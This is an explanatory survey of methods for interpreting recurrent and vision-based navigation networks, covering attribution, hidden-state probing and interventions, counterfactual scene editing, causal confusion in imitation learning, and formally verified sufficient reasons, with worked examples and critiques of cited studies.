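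Attention weights, which set how strongly one part of such a model draws on another, are a popular source of heatmaps because the model already computes them. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) raised the attention on a chosen road user in 50 simulated lane changes and measured how far the planned path moved. Raising it in the first 8 layers moved the path by 2.0 centimetres, and raising it in all 36 moved it by 67.6 centimetres. Attention in this model therefore affects the planned path, mostly through the late layers, and a heatmap taken from the early layers would show very little of that effect. The path tended to shift towards the chosen road user, so an engineer who raised the attention on a cyclist to make the car keep its distance might bring the car closer instead.

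## What does a recurrent network remember, and does it act on it?

A recurrent network keeps traces of earlier observations in its hidden state, so a turn can depend on something the camera recorded two seconds ago. A heatmap of the current image cannot explain such a turn. One way to explain it is to score the earlier observations, much as the methods for perceptrons score speed and distance. Another is to look for information about the route in the hidden state, then change that information to see whether the vehicle behaves differently.

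### How a gradient fades

A recurrent network that has run for 100 steps amounts to one long calculation with 100 observations as its inputs. To find the effect of an observation $x$ made $k$ steps ago, a program multiplies the slopes of all the steps since then:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t-k+1}}{\partial h_{t-k}}\;\frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial x_{t-k}}$$

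Suppose the memory is a single number, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is 1 if an obstacle is in view and 0 otherwise. An obstacle in view now contributes 1 to $h_t$, and one seen three steps ago contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. At ten steps a second, an obstacle seen one second ago contributes about 0.001. The gradient of $h_t$ with respect to that earlier input is also about 0.001, which is correct in this case because the memory has faded.

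In a nonlinear recurrent network, the gradient can vanish while the memory stays. Take $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$, starting from 0. A single glimpse of an obstacle raises $h$ to 0.995, and it stays there. Without the glimpse, $h$ would have remained at 0, so the glimpse is the whole cause of the memory. But three steps later, the gradient with respect to the glimpse is less than a millionth, because tanh is almost flat near 1. Integrated gradients can still attribute the memory to the glimpse, but about 99% of the rise in $h$ happens in the first twentieth of the path from "no obstacle" to "obstacle". A calculation with 20 evenly spaced points would miss most of it, though comparing the sum of the scores with the rise in $h$ would reveal the shortfall.

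Shrinking slopes also hamper training, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, describe. A plain recurrent network learns mostly from recent inputs because the training signal from older ones has died away. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) counters this with a separate store, the cell state $c$:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. A third gate sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. If $f_t$ stays at 0.99, content from three steps ago keeps 97% of its strength and content from 100 steps ago keeps 37%. But the network recalculates the gates at every step, so the rate of forgetting can vary and can't be read from the weights alone.

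### Passing credit back through an LSTM

In a recurrent network, layer-wise relevance propagation passes shares of the command back through earlier time steps as well as through the layers. Apart from small amounts lost on the way, the shares add up to the command. At a weighted sum, each unit $j$ with activity $a_j$ receives credit in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{\sum_i a_i w_{is} + \epsilon_s}\,R_s$$

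where $R_s$ is the credit of unit $s$ in the layer above and $\epsilon_s$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the halving memory received an obstacle signal of 8 three steps ago and a signal of 1 now. It holds 0.125 × 8 + 1 = 2, and each signal gets a credit of 1, although the gradient is eight times larger for the recent one.

The gates need their own rule because they multiply signals instead of adding them. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) proposed giving all the credit to the signal passing through the gate and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues defend this by arguing that a gate controls the flow of information but is not itself information.

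For a vehicle, this rule can leave out the most important cause. Imagine a car whose network stores a desired speed in its cell and closes the output gate at a red light. The speed command drops to nearly zero, so there is almost no credit to distribute. The 2017 paper points out that the gate's value still influences how much credit arrives at the product, but the rule passes none of that credit through the gate to the red light.

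The rule does work on a simple task with a known answer. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add two numbers placed at random in sequences of up to 14 time steps. The scores matched the two numbers and were close to zero elsewhere. Occlusion and gradient times input did equally well, so the task is too easy to show which method to prefer. Relevance propagation needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas occlusion reruns the sequence for every observation it removes.

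### TimeSHAP

Kernel SHAP scores leave out the past when the method is applied only to the current observation and the hidden state is frozen. Treating the hidden state as one more input gives the whole past a single score. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces entire past observations with average ones and reruns the network to give each moment its own Shapley value. The method can also score one input, such as speed, over the whole sequence or at a single moment.

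The number of combinations doubles with every observation, so TimeSHAP looks for an old stretch of the sequence that it can treat as a single input. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer block and calculates the Shapley values of the two, which takes only four combinations. It moves the boundary back in time until the older block's value falls below a chosen threshold. In a test on a bank's fraud detector, this method could cut sequences that the network flagged as fraud to 10% of their length. The latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average, so explaining the current input alone would have missed more than half of it.

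The pruning is riskier on a vehicle because an old block can score near zero when its contents cancel, for example if one remembered obstacle pushes the command left and another pushes it right. The altered histories may also be impossible. A drone that had never seen the stone would not have swerved and would have taken different pictures afterwards, but TimeSHAP removes the stone and keeps the pictures from the swerve. As with impossible mixtures of speed and distance, this tests what the network's calculation depends on, which may differ from what would have happened in flight.

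TimeSHAP explains the output at the end of a sequence, while a navigation network outputs a command at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, adapted TimeSHAP to explain each intermediate output using the observations up to that point.

### The right moment and the wrong input

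In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether such scores identify the right inputs at the right times. They generated 70 artificial datasets in which each example had 50 inputs over 50 time steps, and only a known block of these values carried information about the correct label. They trained LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks that run along the time axis, and kept those with accuracy above 95%. Then they applied about ten scoring methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and occlusion.

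The methods often found the informative time steps but gave high scores to nearly all the inputs at those steps. On a drone, such scores might correctly show that something half a second ago mattered, but not whether it was the obstacle or the airspeed. The methods did worst on LSTMs, where masking the inputs with the highest scores reduced accuracy about as fast as masking inputs at random.

The same methods picked out the right region when Ismail and colleagues gave the data to an ordinary convolutional network as a picture. They conclude that the problem comes from mixing time and inputs in one set of scores, but they do not identify the mathematical cause.

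Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and inputs separately. It masks each time step in turn and adds up how much all the scores change to get that step's importance. For each step above a threshold, it then masks the inputs one by one and calculates their importance the same way. Each input's final score is its importance multiplied by that of its time step. This raised the plain gradient's combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These gains are modest, and they come from a convolutional network, not an LSTM. The method also recalculates all the scores each time it masks a step or an input, up to 2,550 times for one of these examples.

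Later work also tried to change the network. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) applies its fix during training, so it doesn't help an investigator explain a network that has already crashed a drone.

### Reading facts out of the hidden state

Even a correct score for an old observation doesn't show what the network kept of it, so engineers use a probe to predict a chosen fact from the hidden state. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$. Engineers record hidden states in a simulator, which also supplies the true answer, such as the distance to the goal. They then fit the weights and test the probe on journeys not used for fitting.

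A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned to remember the fact. The fact may be plain in the current observation, in which case the network doesn't need to remember it. The probe may also do just as well on an untrained copy of the network, because random weights preserve much of the input. A powerful probe may compute the fact itself from other information in the hidden state. Researchers therefore run the same probe on the observations and on an untrained network, and they often restrict it to a weighted sum of its inputs.

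### iSEE

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of such tests, called iSEE, and applied it to simulated robots in furnished rooms. In object navigation, the robot had to find a named kind of object, such as a bowl. In point navigation, it had to reach a given spot, and a sensor continuously reported the distance and direction to it. In both tasks, a convolutional network processed the image, and a GRU with 512 hidden units combined the result with the goal and supplied the memory. The best network for each task succeeded in 45.8% of object navigation attempts and 92.5% of point navigation attempts.

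Well-trained robots rarely bump into things or retrace their steps, so their own journeys contain few examples of either. The team therefore had a person steer through the rooms, deliberately colliding with things and taking detours, and fed the resulting observations to every network. This gave about 28,000 moments for fitting the probes and 20,000 for testing them, but the hidden states came from journeys the networks would not have taken themselves.

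The probes were sets of decision trees, which can capture more than a weighted sum. They tried to predict several kinds of fact:

- the distance, direction and visibility of the target
- which nearby places the robot could reach, in 12 directions and at three distances
- how far and in which direction it had moved from its starting point
- whether it had been in the same place before

For object navigation, the better network's hidden state contained information about the target, places already visited and reachable places. The probes' predictions of whether the robot could move straight ahead had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth, and their predictions for places behind it were worse. Probes of untrained copies predicted all three kinds of information less well. The probes could not predict collisions well, and they predicted the robot's position relative to its start little better than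 probes of untrained networks did.

In point navigation, the probes could predict which places were reachable in every direction, but surprisingly, they could do so from untrained networks too. To find out why, the team replaced the goal sensor's readings with noise in one test and blanked the images in another. Places in front of the robot were easier to predict than those behind it when the network had only images, and harder when it had only the goal sensor. The team suggests that a change in the distance to the goal shows that the robot has just moved, so the place behind it must be free. A network needs no training to pass on that clue. The untrained network with the larger image processor also had an advantage, because that processor had already learned to recognise objects in photographs.

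Without the untrained copies, an engineer could easily have concluded that the robot had learned a map of free space from practice.

### Switching units off

The team then used Shapley values to find the hidden units that mattered most to each probe. Unit 10 had a high activation when the target was visible, and unit 402 had a high activation when something blocked the way ahead. To test whether the robot needed such units, the team ablated them by fixing each one at its average value while the robot navigated.

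In object navigation, removing 10 target units reduced path efficiency much more than removing 50 random ones. Path efficiency is zero for a failed attempt and, for a successful one, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Removing more target units also lowered the success rate. Removing the units for reachable places reduced path efficiency by less and raised the success rate, which the team suggests may have happened because the robot explored more. In point navigation, removing up to 50 of the units for reachable places had almost no effect.

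A probe can thus read a fact from a hidden state even if the robot's success hardly depends on the units that carry it, so finding "obstacle ahead" in the memory doesn't show that this information keeps the robot safe.

An ablation can mislead too. When the team removed the 50 units most useful for predicting distance from the start in point navigation, success fell almost to zero. This doesn't show that the robot navigated by its distance from the start, because six of those units also helped to predict the distance to the target, and removing only those six reduced success drastically. Some of the top-ranked units for distance from the start were almost constant throughout every journey, so they could hardly have been tracking it.

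The list of facts was also incomplete. Removing half of the units that were irrelevant to every successful probe cut the point robot's success rate from 87.9% to 57.8%, so those units must have been doing something the team had not thought to look for.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

A more specific test than ablation is to change the information instead of removing it, and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies are convolutional LSTMs that run several rounds of calculation before each move. Their hidden states have the same layout as the grid, so each square has its own set of numbers.

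Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better on the hidden state than on the raw observation, and the predicted directions usually joined up into routes.

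To test whether the network followed these routes, the team built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same place. The network normally took the short route. The team added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the player took the long route in 90 to 99% of puzzles, compared with about 30% with random vectors of similar size. For the route of a box, the figures were 56 to 81%, compared with 4 to 32%.

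The result was different on hard puzzles. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) changed the hidden state just enough to raise the probe's reading to a chosen level. The table compares how well four probes predicted future moves with how often changing the hidden state this way altered the next move as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Intended effect, average | Intended effect, best alternative |
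|---|---|---|---|
| Where each box will go | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the player will go | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column counts a success if the team could induce any of the possible alternatives. Its figures are higher partly because it was harder to make the network push a box where it would be trapped. By the table's measure, the probe for the next box was nearly as accurate as the one for box routes, but changing its reading had hardly any effect.

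A low figure doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because the change may have been too crude. The team altered only one square at a time, so the rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) gives another reason. They found individual channels of the hidden state that represent future moves directly. Changing the channels for the player's route altered the next move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the box channels. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the player's channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included both situations. This would also help explain the strong effects in Bush and colleagues' puzzles, where the player had to walk to the boxes before pushing any.

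The same study tested memory separately from current perception. At each step, the team set a channel's stored value to zero but let the network recalculate it from the new observation. Doing this to all 59 channels that held routes reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also tested a random 37 of the route channels, and the drop was 41.3%.

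It is less clear whether these networks search for a plan. Bush and colleagues describe routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with better routes replacing poor ones. The 2024 study looked for a number inside the network that rated competing plans and found none, so it concluded, with low confidence, that the network probably does not search explicitly. The 2025 study traced the growth of routes to the filters between channels, which extend a route one square at a time. Negative values at obstacles spread back along the route and erase its last steps, which lets another route take over. With these filters strengthened by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 grids solved a 40 by 40 puzzle.

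The hidden plan also accounts for the player sometimes walking in circles at the start of a puzzle. The 2024 study found that the plan changes 60% faster during these loops than at other times. The loops apparently give the network time to calculate more before it makes a push it cannot undo. An explanation based only on the current picture could not account for them.

### Giving a maze agent another agent's memory

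Unlike a Sokoban player, who sees the whole board, a robot in a building has to remember what is round the corner. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a network with 128 GRU units to navigate mazes of 10 by 10 squares, with only the 3 by 3 squares around its position as input. Each time it reached the goal, the program returned it to the start without resetting its hidden state. Its routes through the same maze became shorter with each attempt. In 10,000 new mazes it reached the goal 96% of the time.

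Li and Liu turned each route into a small grey image and looked for combinations of hidden units that varied along with the images. The ten strongest pairings all had correlations above 0.8. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020), who used the same technique in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, note that it does not measure how useful a representation is for the task. The baseline is also unclear, because the text of the maze study gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but a figure caption describes strong correlations in the first few pairings.

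The interventions are more informative. An agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Li and Liu gave it the hidden state for the best route through that maze, it needed about 50. It still needed only about 50 when they kept the combinations most closely related to the route and randomised everything else. When they randomised those combinations and kept the rest, it needed about 250 again.

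This is good evidence that the agent uses what those combinations contain. It doesn't establish that they contain a map, because a stored sequence of moves could produce the same improvement. Starting the agent from a different square of the same maze could distinguish the two, because a map would still help but a memorised sequence would not. The paper is also inconsistent about how much randomising harms performance. According to the introduction, it doubled path length and halved success, but the histograms show a return to the normal speed of an agent in an unfamiliar maze.

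### A drone after someone else has steered

A remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system may briefly take over from a drone's navigation network. The network's memory keeps updating during the override, but the observations now result from someone else's steering. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied what happens when the network gets control back. (UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, is an aviation term for a drone.)

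The simulated drone flies at 1.5 metres per second across a flat area of 20 by 20 metres with ten other moving aircraft. It observes at most three of them, with delays and gaps, and the goal disappears from its inputs for 40 steps out of every 45. A perceptron without memory succeeded in about 10% of flights even when there were only three other aircraft. The recurrent network, an LSTM with 64 hidden units, learned to cope with all ten.

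The team fitted linear probes on 250 flights and tested them on 250 others. They measured decodability as

$$D = 1 - \mathrm{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the typical error after rescaling each fact to have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0. The drone's position scored 0.80 to 0.86 and the distance to the nearest aircraft 0.72. For the same facts ten steps earlier the scores were 0.72 to 0.84, and for 30 steps earlier they were 0.55 to 0.64. The drone's next command scored highest, at 0.91, but the network calculates the command from this hidden state, so that score is no surprise.

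To measure the effect of an override, the team simulated 500 matched pairs of flights for each condition. The two flights in a pair began identically and had the same random disturbances, but in one a supervisor took over for 10 or 20 steps (one or two seconds). The team used several kinds of supervisor, including one that steered well and one that steered towards other aircraft. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of its end, to avoid attributing the supervisor's mistakes to the network.

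After the override, most facts were harder to read from the hidden state, especially facts about the past. New observations can restore information about the current distance to another aircraft, but not about where that aircraft was three seconds ago. A lower probe score might only mean that the network had started to store the same facts differently, so the team also fitted new probes to the interrupted flights and subtracted an estimate of such shifts. In the quarter of flights with the smallest loss of information, 39% failed although their uninterrupted twins succeeded, compared with 54% in the quarter with the largest loss. Greater information loss was still associated with more of these failures after the team accounted for how far the override had moved and turned the drone.

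In the next experiment, the team transplanted the hidden state and cell state from the interrupted drone into its uninterrupted twin at the moment of handback, leaving the twin's position and current observation unchanged. This raised the rate of later collisions by 4.6%. The team does not specify whether this figure is in percentage points or is a relative increase. The effect would be substantial in percentage points, since overrides caused a later collision in about 15% of pairs in the main comparison, but slight as a relative increase.

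Either way, the transplant shows that the drone acts on its memory. It is weaker evidence that the override damaged the memory. The two drones had been flying apart for 20 steps, so the transplanted memory described a different place from the one the twin was in, and even an undamaged memory could have caused collisions. The missing control is a transplant from a third drone that had flown to a similar place without an override.

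Other tests help to explain why the trouble lasts. When an interrupted network and its twin received the same observations, the difference between their hidden states steadily shrank. In simulated flights it shrank much less. A different memory leads to a different command, which takes the drone somewhere else, and the new observations there keep the memories different. Wiping the memory at handback made collisions more frequent, so the memory still helped even after an override. One override of 20 steps caused 48% of flights to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about 30% for four overrides of five steps each.

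The team then trained three redesigned networks. Each receives the command it proposed at the previous step and a signal showing whether someone overrode it. The first combines this information with the other observations before the LSTM, the second processes it in a separate LSTM, and the third uses it to strengthen or weaken features of the environment before they enter the memory. The best had 74% fewer collisions after handback than the standard LSTM, which was also trained with overrides. In 40 flights per network in which a human operator took over, failures attributable to the override fell from about 65% to between 21 and 25%.

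Facts were also easier to read from the redesigned networks' memories after an override, which fits the team's explanation that better-preserved memory prevents collisions. But these networks have information about when someone else has been steering, and they may use it in other ways, such as by relying less on memory just after handback. Repeating the transplant with these networks would help distinguish the two explanations.

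## What would have had to be different for the network to decide otherwise?

A counterfactual is a small change to the scene that would have changed the network's decision. For example, the drone might have flown straight on if the stone had been a metre further left. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual describes a second scene with a different command, and anyone with access to the network can check it by running the network on that scene.

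### The smallest change

Researchers usually treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. For a network $f$, an actual input $x$ and a different decision $y'$, they look for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

The first term is large when the output is far from $y'$, and $D$ measures the size of the change. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search barely changes the scene and the decision stays the same. If it is too small, the search makes changes that were not needed to alter the decision.

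The braking unit from the section on perceptrons stops the vehicle if its speed $v$ is greater than the distance $d$ to the obstacle, and otherwise lets it go. At $v = 3$ and $d = 1$ the vehicle stops. To make it go, the difference between speed and distance has to fall by 2. The nearest such point in a straight line is $v = 2$, $d = 2$, which is 1.41 away, while changing only the speed or only the distance means moving by 2. If $D$ adds up the changes instead, the total is 2 for all three options. If a unit of speed also counts double, the smallest change is to leave the speed alone and move the obstacle back to a distance of 3.

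A counterfactual needs no baseline, but the investigator has to decide what counts as a small change, and that decision can determine the answer. The altered scene should also be possible. If the network takes both distance and time to collision as inputs, a search that changes the distance must change the time to match. For a steering command, the investigator also has to specify how much the command must change, for example from a turn of 12 degrees to one of less than 5.

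### Why changing pixels produces noise

The smallest change to a camera image that would reverse a network's decision is usually one that nobody can see. Suppose a network's "go" score is a weighted sum of 13,200 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the score has to rise by 1. Repainting an object of 100 pixels could do this if every pixel changed by the full range, which would put the new image at a straight-line distance of 10 from the original. Changing all 13,200 pixels by less than 0.008 each, in whichever direction helps, also raises the score by 1, but the distance is only 0.87. A search for the smallest change will therefore return the second option, which looks like faint noise.

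Such an image is an adversarial example, like the altered photograph of a dog and a cat that a network labelled "airliner". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the change means. Keeping the altered image close to the original doesn't rule out adversarial examples, since their noise changes the image very little. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) makes the related objection that closeness alone ignores which inputs are common in the data.

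The usual remedy is a generator, a second network trained to turn a short code $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$. The search then changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\min_{z}\; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, D(z_0, z)$$

where $z_0$ is the code that best reproduces the original image. Faint noise is hard to produce this way, because the codes mostly control things like the colour of a car.

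### Repainting and moving the traffic

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to street scenes. It first labels every pixel as road, car, building, traffic light or one of 16 other classes, then gives each class in the picture its own code. The search changes the codes over 100 steps but keeps the outlines fixed, so it can change a traffic light's colour or switch off brake lights but cannot move a car. The network under study decided from a single picture whether the car could move forward or had to stop, and did no steering.

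More than 99.5% of the altered pictures changed the decision. Adversarial noise can also change almost any decision, so the realism of the pictures is more relevant. The team measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. STEEX scored 58.8, compared with 141.6 for an earlier method, while another method produced almost uniformly grey pictures. STEEX's street scenes were clearly less realistic than its portraits of faces, which scored 22 to 27.

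Restricting the search to one class of object gave the most useful results. In one scene, changing only the traffic light to green switched the decision from "stop" to "move forward", although a stopped car blocked the way. When only buildings could be altered, green or red gleams on the facades could also change the decision.

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) can also move objects. Its generator builds a scene from 40 blobs, each with a position, size, shape, angle and a code for its appearance. It learned without labels which blob represents which object. $D$ adds up the absolute changes to all these numbers, which favours changing a few blobs over changing all of them slightly. OCTET's pictures were more realistic than STEEX's by the same measure. For a network that judged whether the car could go left, one counterfactual moved the parked cars on the left closer, and another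 added a double line to the road. In a scene where the network had not decided to stop, adding a second car with its brake lights on made it decide to stop, which the team had not expected.

They also tested whether people learned anything from the pictures. They deliberately trained a "turn right" network with a flaw that let cars on the left affect its decision. Forty people studied examples of its decisions, and half of these people also saw counterfactuals. Everyone then predicted the network's decisions on new images. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others and 50% for guessing. When asked to describe the network, 65% of the people who had seen counterfactuals mentioned the left side, and none of the others did. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers already knew what the flaw was. However, the others had no explanation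 at all, so the study doesn't show that counterfactuals work better than heatmaps.

Engineers can also choose the edit themselves, as Gagvani and colleagues did with the traffic light. This tests one suspicion about a planner, while a search may find causes that nobody had suspected.

### The network's bias or the generator's

When a picture from STEEX or OCTET changes the decision, the network's response is real, but the picture may not resemble anything a camera would record. The gleams on the facades may show that the network treats any patch of red as a traffic light. Or the generator may produce them only when a search pushes its codes to unusual values, in which case the flaw might never matter on a road.

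The generator also limits what the search can find. STEEX can't reveal that the network reacts to a car's position, because it never moves cars. Neither system can add an object that its generator never learned to draw, so the search might miss that a network ignores fallen trees. And if rain and headlights always occurred together in the generator's training pictures, the generator might change both when only one affected the decision.

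Some of the difference may come from copying the scene. Jacob and colleagues note that the generator doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so regions outside the chosen class can change slightly. The fair comparison is therefore between the altered picture and the generator's unaltered copy. OCTET's copying step includes a term that keeps the network's internal features close to those for the original photograph, which makes the network more likely to reach the same decision on the copy.

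One of the STEEX experiments shows how to separate bias in the generator from bias in the network. The team trained three networks to judge whether a face looked young, one from the top of the picture, one from the middle and one from the bottom. The counterfactuals changed mostly hats and hair for the first network, noses, glasses and eyes for the second, and necks and necklaces for the third. All three networks were tested with the same generator, so the differences had to come from the networks. The equivalent test for street scenes would be to generate counterfactuals for several driving networks with one generator, and then to photograph or stage the most worrying scenes.

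### The brake light on the dashboard

A network can rely on a wrong cue and still make few mistakes on recorded drives. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car whose network learns from a human driver. The camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. People usually brake for several moments, so when the light is on, the driver is very likely still braking. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

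Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong on the first frame of each braking and on the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. But when this network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake and the light never comes on, even if a pedestrian is in the way.

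The light and the braking occur together in every recording, so replaying more recordings would not reveal the problem. Switching on the light above an empty road, or covering it when a pedestrian steps out, separates the two. A human driver would ignore both changes, while the network would brake in the first case and drive on in the second. The smallest counterfactual change that would stop the network from braking is to darken the light. A heatmap might highlight both the light and the pedestrian without showing whether the network would have braked without the pedestrian.

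de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games. They added the previous action to the network's input, as a number or as a small symbol on the screen. The networks predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without the extra information, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the symbol had the lower error on recordings it had not trained on and still earned less reward when it played.

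In a driving simulator study by Wang and co-workers, which the paper cites, a network that received the car's past positions matched held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The results varied widely, and they don't establish why the network did worse, since extra inputs can harm a network in other ways. They are still a reason for caution about recurrent networks, whose hidden state can hold traces of past actions even when no lamp is in view.

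To fix this, the team trained one network with a random set of its inputs blanked out each time, let it act with different sets blanked out, and kept the choice of inputs that earned the most reward. In Pong, this kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol. The method needs inputs that separate the cue from everything else, so for images the team first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 to 50 numbers. They did not test the method on driving. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting conditions to find and mask such cues, without asking the expert anything more. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls the same fault the "latching problem" and treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

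### Sufficient reasons

A counterfactual identifies a change that would have altered the decision. The opposite question is which inputs were enough to guarantee it. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that, held fixed, guarantees the same decision whatever the other inputs do within stated bounds. For a set $A$ of fixed inputs, a bound $\varepsilon$ on how far each of the others may move, and a tolerance $\delta$ for numerical outputs, the condition is

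$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_A = x_A \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A$$

A set of inputs is a reason for a decision such as stop or go if holding those inputs fixed keeps the decision the same when the other inputs change. The set of all inputs always meets this condition, so researchers look for minimal reasons, from which no input can be dropped.

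At $v = 3$ and $d = 1$, the stop-or-go rule gives different reasons for different bounds:

| How far each input may move | Smallest sets of inputs whose change can release the brake | Minimal sufficient reasons for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | None | The empty set: the vehicle stops anyway |
| From 1 to just under 2 | Speed and distance together | Speed alone, or distance alone |
| 2 or more | Speed alone, or distance alone | Speed and distance together |

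The last two columns are inversely related. If the brake releases only when both inputs change, fixing either one keeps the vehicle stopped, but if changing either input alone can release it, both must be fixed. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that every sufficient reason contains at least one input from every set whose change can alter the decision. The paper uses this rule to find the smallest sufficient reasons, because collecting those sets is often faster than searching for the smallest reason directly.

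### How a solver proves a reason

A solver can prove that a reason is sufficient because it covers every allowed scene at once, whereas testing even a million random scenes could miss an exception. To prove that distance alone suffices when speed may change by up to 1, the solver holds $d$ at 1 and lets $v$ range from 2 to 4. The difference $v - d$ then lies between 1 and 3, so it is positive and the vehicle always stops.

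In a larger network, the solver passes such ranges from layer to layer. If a unit's range includes both positive and negative numbers, the solver can treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a weighted sum that the solver can check exactly. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the number of units. Engineers use the same solvers to prove that a network obeys a safety rule.

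*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) builds a reason by going through the inputs one at a time. For each input, the solver checks whether the decision is certain to stay the same when that input and all those already released vary within the bounds. If it is, VeriX releases the input. If not, VeriX keeps it in the reason, and the solver returns an example in which the decision changes. Each input in the finished reason therefore comes with its own counterfactual, which needs no extra computation.

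If VeriX starts with speed in the stop-or-go rule with bounds of 1, it can release speed because distance alone is sufficient. When it then tries to release distance, the solver returns $v = 2$, $d = 2$, where the vehicle goes, so the reason is "distance". If VeriX had started with distance, the reason would have been "speed". Both are correct, but someone given only one could wrongly conclude that the other input didn't matter. VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the output least when changed alone. For handwritten digits, this order gave an average reason of 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

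### The taxiing aircraft

VeriX's navigation example is a perceptron that helps keep an aircraft on a taxiway. The network uses a 27 by 54 pixel greyscale image from a camera on the right wing to estimate how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline, so that a controller can correct the aircraft's position. The network has hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an average error of 0.82 metres.

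With bounds of 5% on each pixel's brightness, the reasons mostly traced the centreline and a more distant line. In some pictures they also included an empty area at the bottom centre. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network's decision depends on the centreline being absent there, which a heatmap of bright objects could easily miss. In images of digits, dark background pixels similarly helped to rule out other digits.

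The proof does not support the paper's suggestion that the 5% bound covers changes in brightness caused by the weather, and that taxiing therefore "will not be compromised". The guarantee applies only while the pixels in the reason keep exactly the same values, but a cloud darkens every pixel. Proving robustness to the cloud would require letting all the pixels vary.

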